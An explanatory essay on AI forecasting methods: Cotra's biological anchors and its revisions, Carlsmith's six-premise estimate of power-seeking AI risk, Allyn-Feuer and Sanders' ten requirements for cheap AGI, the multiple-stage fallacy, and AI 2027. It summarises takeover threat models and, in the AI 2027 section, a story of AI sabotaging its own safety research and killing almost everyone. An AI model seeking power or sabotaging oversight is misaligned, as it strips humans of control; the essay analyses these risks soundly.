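For the three horizon hypotheses, Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does and inferred the size of a comparable model. She then used published results on how training scales to estimate how many examples the model would need. A model ten times as large needed about 6.3 times as many examples (10^0.8), and each example took ten times as much computation to process, so training took about 63 times as much computation. Lengthening each example from a second to an hour had an even larger effect,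 multiplying the computation by 3,600.

The research group Epoch AI explains that Cotra gave the hypotheses a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% in case all of them were far too low. This 10% completes the partition as a catch-all, but it covers only the case where transformative AI is harder to train than any of the hypotheses suggest.

### From computation to a date

The next step is to estimate how much computation a leading AI project could afford in each year. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task requires, so Cotra counted them as if they were extra computation. The total is known as effective compute:

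effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

For each hypothesis i, P_i(by t) is the probability that the requirement is no higher than the effective compute affordable by year t. With w_i as the weight of each hypothesis, the overall probability is:

P(by year t) = Σ w_i × P_i(by t)

In this example with invented numbers, effective compute is 10²⁴ operations in 2020 and grows tenfold every two and a half years, reaching 10²⁸ in 2030, 10³² in 2040 and 10³⁶ in 2050. Under each hypothesis, the compute requirement falls within a range, with probability spread evenly over the powers of ten in that range.

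| Hypothesis | Operations required | Weight | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| High | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| None of these | Far more | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.615 |

The figure for 2050, for example, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.615. The probability passes one half in 2046, the median date.

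The weights should change as time passes. If 2030 arrives without transformative AI, half of the low hypothesis's probability has been ruled out, so its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Dividing all four weights by their new total of 0.9 gives 0.11, 0.56, 0.22 and 0.11.

The result is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the weights. Moving 0.1 of weight from the middle hypothesis to the low one brings the median forward by less than two years, to 2045. If effective compute instead grew tenfold every 15 months, the median would be 2033.

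### Cotra's dates and how she revised them

Astral Codex Ten's 2022 explainer, *Biological Anchors*, gives the results of Cotra's report as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra usually rounded the median to 2050. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036 for the conservative version, and a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036 for the aggressive version.

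In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she no longer assumed a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting AI could soon automate everything else. If human researchers would need ten years to make that further progress, AI that made them ten times as fast would cut the time to one year.

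The lower bar also made the short-horizon hypothesis more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require very long training examples. A model that only had to write code and run experiments might not need that ability. She also added a hypothesis for larger versions of GPT-3.

Research on a model called Chinchilla, however, pushed Cotra toward later timelines. It showed that to make the best use of computation, the number of training examples should grow in proportion to the model's size, faster than she had assumed. A brain-sized model would therefore need more training. Commenters objected that finding a more efficient way to train AI could hardly be a reason to expect it later. Both positions make sense, because Cotra held the model's size fixed while her critics held its performance fixed.

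Cotra has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI.

### A route that was not on the list

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue with past forecasters and Open Philanthropy. One forecaster is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who studied the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

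Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would try to predict when human-level AI will arrive by asking when computers could draw 20 watts.

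If AI arrives as late as 2040, Yudkowsky expects researchers to get there by "some route that you don't know how to take". If it arrives by 2025 using known methods, a forecast of 2050 was wrong. He adds that such forecasts are more likely to overestimate the compute required than to underestimate it. As knowledge accumulates, people will probably find a method that needs less compute than any known today. Adding more anchors and widening the ranges doesn't correct for this.

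Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky doubts that such a rate can account for new ideas. He calculates that her rate implied researchers using only 2006 methods could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, which he plainly doesn't believe.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answers mostly by quoting the report to show that Cotra had considered other routes. She wrote that once one route becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly take that route "or any cheaper route". By that reasoning, her probabilities should be too low. She still treated them as a central estimate, partly because shortages of data, safety testing or regulation could delay AI even after the computation became affordable.

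The worked example gives a probability of 0.325 by 2040. A separate one-in-five chance that someone finds a cheap route missing from the list by then would raise the total to 1 − 0.675 × 0.8, or 0.46. The 10% reserve doesn't account for this possibility, because it adds probability only to later dates.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training the biological anchors report describes. He uses that report to set limits on reasonable probability estimates. By 2060, even some absurdly large training runs should be affordable, and researchers will have had 40 years to solve other problems. He therefore puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 50% and finds it hard to understand anyone who says less than 25% or more than 75%. For 2036, his limits are 10% and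 50%.

This argument works better against very late dates than against early ones. If computation becomes plentiful, someone who expects a long wait has to explain what else will cause the delay. One possibility is that current methods will never be enough, which Yudkowsky thought probable and Karnofsky thought improbable. But plentiful computation in 2060 is no reason to keep the probability for 2036 below 50%, since a route that needs less computation could turn up at any time. It is now hard to defend 50% as the upper limit of reasonable opinion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that central estimates for human-level AI from prediction markets and computation-based models fall in the 2030s.

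Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about what Moravec's record shows. Yudkowsky sees a failed method that people keep repeating, usually concluding that AI is about 30 years away. Karnofsky replies that if transformative AI arrives around the middle of this century, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology nobody knew how to build.

### Which inputs were wrong

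No one can yet score the median date, but several inputs were forecasts for the early 2020s and can be checked. In 2025 John Crox compared them with data from Epoch AI while reviewing a later model by Tom Davidson, who had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies most of Crox's findings to Cotra's report.

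Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs, which also added to total compute. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%, or threefold. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

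Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers could not test their improvements on it directly, and chose a halving time of two to three years. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and progress on the most advanced models was much faster.

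Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI as about twelve powers of ten. To show how much each error mattered, the table gives a simplified calculation of how long it would take to close that gap from 2020 at various constant growth rates.

| Inputs | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Gap closed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
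| Cotra's | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with the AlexNet rate | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with actual algorithmic progress | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 2033 |
| All actual rates | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because her model had spending growth slow down and gave some weight to much higher requirements. Replacing only the algorithmic input removes nine of the ten years between the first and last rows. Using the AlexNet rate unadjusted would have removed only four years, so most of the error came from relying on an unrepresentative task. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

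Several people had noticed the weak input years earlier. Cotra herself wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still used a doubling time of 2.5 years, when newer data suggested one year. They could find the problem because she had stated the number and its source. Kahn and Wiener gave few reasons for their hundred innovations, so critics could say which ones had failed to appear but not which assumption to change.

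Marius Hobbhahn went further by changing the inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he explains that he first collected his disagreements, then adapted the model, and would have argued for later dates if it had produced them. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges. In the invented example, giving the faster growth rate a one-in-four chance raises the probability by 2030 from 0.10 to 0.16, even though the most likely rate is unchanged.

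The drawback of replaceable inputs is that a forecaster can adjust them until the answer looks right. Yudkowsky suspected that something like this had produced a date 30 years away. Similarly, Crox's date of 2030 looks reassuring partly because many people in the field now expect AI around then. A better test is to compare a model's predictions with events as they happen, which Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions do for the most influential models.

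The retrospectives provide less evidence about the list of hypotheses. Yudkowsky expected dates earlier than 2050, and opinion has moved in his direction, but Astral Codex Ten finds no new paradigm behind the change. So far, known methods have improved faster than Cotra expected. The post also finds that removing every hypothesis except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the median, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. It leaves open whether this balance came from good design or luck.

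Astral Codex Ten claims that events have ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. This argument seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learns from. A model trained on short examples may be able to do long tasks, so the hypothesis could still be true. The newer AI Futures Model drops the comparison with biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

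## Multiplying premises: two reports on AI risk and AI timelines

Cotra's forecast adds up weighted hypotheses, any one of which could be right. Two other reports on AI multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, used six premises to estimate the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070, and got about 5%. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used ten to estimate the chance that AI can do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, and got 0.4%. Critics of this method argue that multiplying many subjective probabilities almost always gives a low number, whatever the subject.

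### Six premises for a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power is useful for almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goal might have a reason to take power from the people who could stop it.

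| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
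| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in Carlsmith's sense, is an event that drastically reduces how good civilisation's future could realistically be.

The last column shows his probability that each premise is the first to fail. There is a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and a 31% chance that people can and want to build them but safe ones turn out not to be much harder. Together these account for about two-thirds of the probability. He based the first figure on his own view of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research. He was least sure about the third premise. He expected perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and testing might reveal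 many problems before anyone used it. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

Small changes in the premises' probabilities compound. If each of the first five were 15% higher than Carlsmith's estimate, so that 40% became 46% and 80% became 92%, the overall probability would double to 10%. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

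Carlsmith described his result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, or release one by accident. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises: APS systems are possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from the long version. The short version's probability should be at least as high, because it drops the requirement for strong incentives. He warns that differences this small are noise, but this one shows how hard it is to keep two versions of the same argument consistent, even for someone who is trying to.

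### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains comments and probability estimates from twelve of them. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. In 2023, Carlsmith added estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, recruited by the company Good Judgment. The table compares the estimates of three reviewers, Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

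| Premise | Carlsmith | Daniel Kokotajlo | Ben Garfinkel | David Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
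| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million, but the two nearly agree on the first and last premises. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth. Thorstad doubted that AI systems would seek power in the way the argument requires and that they could disempower people permanently. Kokotajlo thought much of the case for optimism relied on early accidents serving as warnings, and he saw many ways that a suitable warning might not come. From the overall estimates alone, readers would have learned only that Kokotajlo was very worried and Thorstad was not.

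The superforecasters put the chance of the first three premises all being true at 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, and the chance of the last three, given the first three, at 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They were more worried than he was about dangerous AI being built, but far less worried about people failing to deal with it. Part of this difference is ethical, since the sixth premise partly depends on how good a future run by AI systems might be. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would raise the superforecasters' product for all six premises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

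The premises also revealed answers that are hard to reconcile. In the same exercise, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas. The definitions differ, so both estimates could be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to explain a twofold gap.

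He lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how much a good record on short-term questions should count when forecasting decades ahead.

### Ten requirements for cheap, general AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to answer a question that Open Philanthropy had set for an essay contest. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

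The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that is in wide use by 2043 and costs no more than $25 an hour, including training and any robot body it needs. An AI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not qualify if it was too expensive to replace ordinary workers. They called AI that met this standard "transformative AGI" and thought it rather likely by 2100.

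| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots are in mass production | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
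| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of these figures are little more than informed guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write "hard to say" beside the first two. They based the figure for algorithms mainly on tasks that AI had not mastered by 2023. Researchers had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and still couldn't make it crawl or eat. They also list 31 predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and grade 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided.

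The third requirement has the lowest probability and involves the most calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. An AGI that used as much computation as a brain would then still cost about 1,000 times too much, so AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They give an 80% chance that AGI will require between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a thousandth of the brain's computation is enough is about 17%, close to the 16% from their fuller calculation.

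This step depends heavily on the estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. Hans Moravec's estimate, 10¹³, is at least ten million times lower. In the same rough calculation, using it would raise the probability of low running costs from 17% to about 90%, but the final answer only from 0.4% to about 2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would take this as a sign that their conclusion is robust, while a critic would object that multiplying ten factors produces a small number almost regardless of what anyone knows about brains.

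Later data bear indirectly on several of the factors. The comparison of Cotra's inputs with actual trends, which Astral Codex Ten summarised in 2026, found that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year, much faster than she had expected. This is some reason to give better algorithms more than 60%. If the first AGI needed as much computation as a brain, and better software alone then cut its running costs threefold a year, the thousandfold gap would close in a little over six years. However, running costs may not fall as fast as training costs, and the first AGI would have to arrive by about 2036 to leave enough time. The same comparison found no sign of a surprise in hardware prices. The boom in data centres makes the growth in chip production look more plausible, but it is still far from the scale of perhaps a billion silicon wafers that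 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind if AGI's needs turn out to be large.

The probabilities of the last five requirements multiply to 38%, which cuts the result from 1.1% to 0.4%. Read literally, they should be close to 1, because if AGI already exists, runs cheaply, controls robots in mass production and has all the chips and power it needs by 2043, there is little left for a war or a depression to prevent. They make more sense if the first five describe a world without disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that it might be better to estimate chip production assuming nothing derails it. Correcting the last five probabilities would still leave the result at about 1%.

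They also concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low. To reach 10%, the ten would need a geometric mean of about 79%, and theirs is 58%. They argue that the low result fairly reflects how demanding the goal is, and defend the method against two objections. The first is that they have overlooked other routes. They reply that their requirements are general and don't assume any particular kind of algorithm. Their one strong assumption is that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on silicon chips from expensive factories.

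The second charge is that they multiplied unconditional probabilities. They reply that they raised some estimates and lowered others, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. A world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. But it would also be more likely to regulate AI, and a country whose rival had just invented AGI might go to war.

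### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He named six stages Trump would have to get through, from the early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI safety, uses the case to describe an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named. The forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. This can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that later happen.

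Several mistakes can make the product too low. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky, who put "first and foremost" the mistake of multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard. If Trump had already won four stages, he would probably be a much stronger candidate than he had seemed, but imagining those wins changes people's minds less than seeing them. People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. They overlook ways to skip a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. Sceptics may also be tempted to add more stages.

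To see how much the first mistake matters, suppose a plan has six steps that all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether a candidate is a gifted campaigner. Each step has a 90% chance of success if he is and a 10% chance if he isn't. If he is equally likely to be gifted or not, each step taken alone has a 50% chance of success.

| Step | Taken alone | Given that the earlier steps succeeded | True probability of succeeding so far |
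|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% | 26.6% |

Multiplying the second column gives 1.6%. The true answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%, 17 times as high. Only the first step has a 50% chance of success. Success there makes it 90% likely that the candidate is gifted, so the second step's probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After that, further successes add almost no information.

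Under the same model, Silver's initial forecast could have been right even if his reasoning was wrong. Suppose he had thought there was only a 4% chance that Trump was a gifted campaigner. The probability of passing all six stages would then have been 0.04 × 0.9⁶, or about 2%, close to his forecast. But four wins would have made it almost certain that Trump was gifted, so the chance of passing the last two would have been 81%. A forecast of 2% in August was therefore compatible with a probability near the market's 75% in March, but treating each stage as an even bet was not. Arbital likewise allows that Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance.

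Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way, and calls it "a doomed methodology". That seems too strong, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem and can't be the source of the error. Carlsmith discussed the fallacy in his report. He replied that showing one method to be biased doesn't make another one better, that some events do require many things to happen, and that anyone who skips the steps may not notice how many there are. The forecasters in Istanbul multiplied too little when they rated an invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone.

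Still, people do seem to get lower probabilities when they multiply premises than when they estimate the answer directly. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he worried about the fallacy. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, and he later said he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against their stated 1%, though part of the gap may be statistical, since the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the individual products. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were surprised by how low their own answer was.

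We can't tell from this which number to believe. The product may be too low because people didn't condition strongly enough on the earlier steps, or the direct estimate may be too high because a story about AI taking over is vivid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take the second view and recommend multiplication to correct intuition. The gap between the two numbers is still a reason to recheck the steps, and forecasters who report only the product won't see it.

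### Is disaster the chain, or survival?

Nate Soares, a long-standing colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a more specific complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He wrote that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for his three-premise version. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the method more than the facts about AI.

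Soares's answers to the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that using all six premises would lower the figure, and his quick guesses then came to 69%. He thought the real risk was higher than either figure, partly because he expected that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against such framing effects by also stating his argument in positive terms. In that version, humanity avoids catastrophe if APS systems are impossible, if safe ones aren't much harder to build, or if the unsafe ones don't cause a disaster. He put the probability of at least one of these at about 95%. Soares objected that this was no check, because disaster still required every step to go wrong, so even odds on each would again produce a low risk.

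Soares suggested multiplying the conditions for survival instead. Someone might say that for humanity to be alive in 2070, it needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). These probabilities are equally moderate, but multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares used these numbers only to illustrate the framing, not as his own estimates.

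If three independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of disaster is 12.5% when disaster requires all three and 87.5% when survival does. Partition dependence produces the same kind of reversal when people assign probabilities to a list of outcomes. Someone who splits the probability equally would give AGI a 9% chance if 2 outcomes on the list include it and 20 don't, and a 91% chance if those numbers were reversed.

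Multiplication requires every step to be necessary, and Carlsmith's premises meet that requirement better than Soares's. Soares's steps may not all be necessary. If the technical problem is easy, humanity may not need 20 years to prepare, and a less careful research culture might be good enough. Each such exception adds to the chance of survival. As Carlsmith told Soares, almost any story of an AI takeover includes enormous damage followed by disempowerment, and most include strong incentives to build the systems and difficulty in making them safe. His list would still be incomplete if a disaster could easily happen without one of those, for instance if safety were easy but developers bungled it anyway.

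Soares also has reasons for thinking that survival is harder to achieve than catastrophe. He thinks civilisation would waste any warning it got, as he believes it did with the coronavirus pandemic. He also doubts that it would get one, because he thinks few systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, argued that avoiding catastrophe until 2070 is not enough unless the world also reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who accepts these arguments about AI and institutions should assign catastrophe a higher probability, whether the premises being multiplied are conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

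*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the two approaches. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive because catastrophe requires all six conditions. Soares later set out a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Disjunctive models can overstate risk. If someone lists five unrelated routes to disaster and gives each a 20% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A sixth route with the same chance would raise it to 74%. A worried forecaster can therefore raise the estimate by adding routes, much as a sceptic can lower a conjunctive estimate by adding stages. Treating related routes as unrelated also exaggerates the total.

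Carlsmith replied to Soares that a good formulation of an argument should bring out its "true conjunctiveness". Winning the lottery, then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, is a chain of separate events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. If one underlying fact drives several steps, he recommended making that fact a premise. For example, Silver could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was an effective campaigner, then estimated Trump's chances if he was and if he was not.

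The same method shows how much Carlsmith's estimate could change. Suppose that the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on whether AI developers and governments are careless or careful, with equal probability. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60% | 90% | 70% | 37.8% |
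| Careful | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 19.3% |

Multiplying the three averages would give 10.4%. With the correct 19.3%, the probability of the whole chain becomes 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.193 × 0.95, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the original 5.1%. To get 9.5% by multiplying the premises one by one, a forecaster would have to give the fourth premise 78% and the fifth 62%.

Carlsmith meant his 65% and 40% to account for the earlier premises, in which case they need no such correction. But he told Soares that he had been thinking about raising the fifth premise's probability, because a world where AI causes $1 trillion of damage is more likely to lose control of AI altogether. Doubling that probability to 80% would by itself bring the total to just over 10%.

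## AI 2027: a single detailed story about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave one of the highest risk estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, has also forecast AI by writing dated stories. *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) described the next five years year by year. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group he founded, described how AI might overtake people within three years and later kill almost everyone. Both are single-story forecasts, but *AI 2027* also uses decomposition, in a mathematical model that supports the story's dates.

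### How the authors wrote the stories

*What 2026 Looks Like* grew out of an online workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank. As Kokotajlo recalls in Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), some participants wrote about a day in someone's life in 2035, while he wrote a timeline. He then spent about two months expanding it, working half-time. Going year by year made him consider questions he would otherwise have missed. For example, once everyone was talking to chatbots, people would ask about the chatbots' feelings. Companies might then train them to give dull answers, and customers might demand more personality.

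The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't know when Kokotajlo wrote the post could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, Alexander says, never came. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo himself thinks that dozens of people could have done as well but never wrote their expectations down. Without their predictions for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of his success was skill.

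*AI 2027* took much more work. Kokotajlo estimates that five people worked on it full-time for over half a year. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024 and asking what would happen next. When they reached the wildest parts of 2027, they paused to run wargames for ideas. In one game, the players used advanced AI to design a reliable lie detector. It let rival governments check that they were both keeping to a treaty, but a president also used it to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. More than 100 people, including think-tank and congressional staff, commented on the December 2024 draft. Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

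Five supplements cover computation, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI's goals and security. Eli Lifland, another author, explained to Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, how these relate to the story. The authors made the computation forecast early and used its numbers directly in the story. They listed several possible goals for AI and used the one they thought most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. They made the timelines forecast late, when moving the story to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting, so it mostly explains why they found their dates reasonable.

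### The story and its two-part model

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027, AI has almost fully automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Over the rest of the year, AI keeps improving AI until it is far better than the best people at every mental task. There are signs that it is sabotaging research into its own safety. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

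The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, AI comes to control the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and builds AI that shares people's goals. The authors considered the first ending more likely and included the second partly to avoid seeming too certain. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but Lifland says they couldn't make the international politics believable.

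The model behind AI 2027's dates has two parts. The first estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding in AI research, a milestone the authors call the superhuman coder. The second estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, but each discovery may also be harder than the last.

The two parts are not independent. As Lifland told Filan, if coding automation comes early, it probably took less computation and fewer new ideas than expected, and the same may be true of the remaining steps. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by early 2027 and, averaged over all possible arrival dates, a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within a year. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of both. But if early arrival raises the second probability to 70%, the chance of both is 21%.

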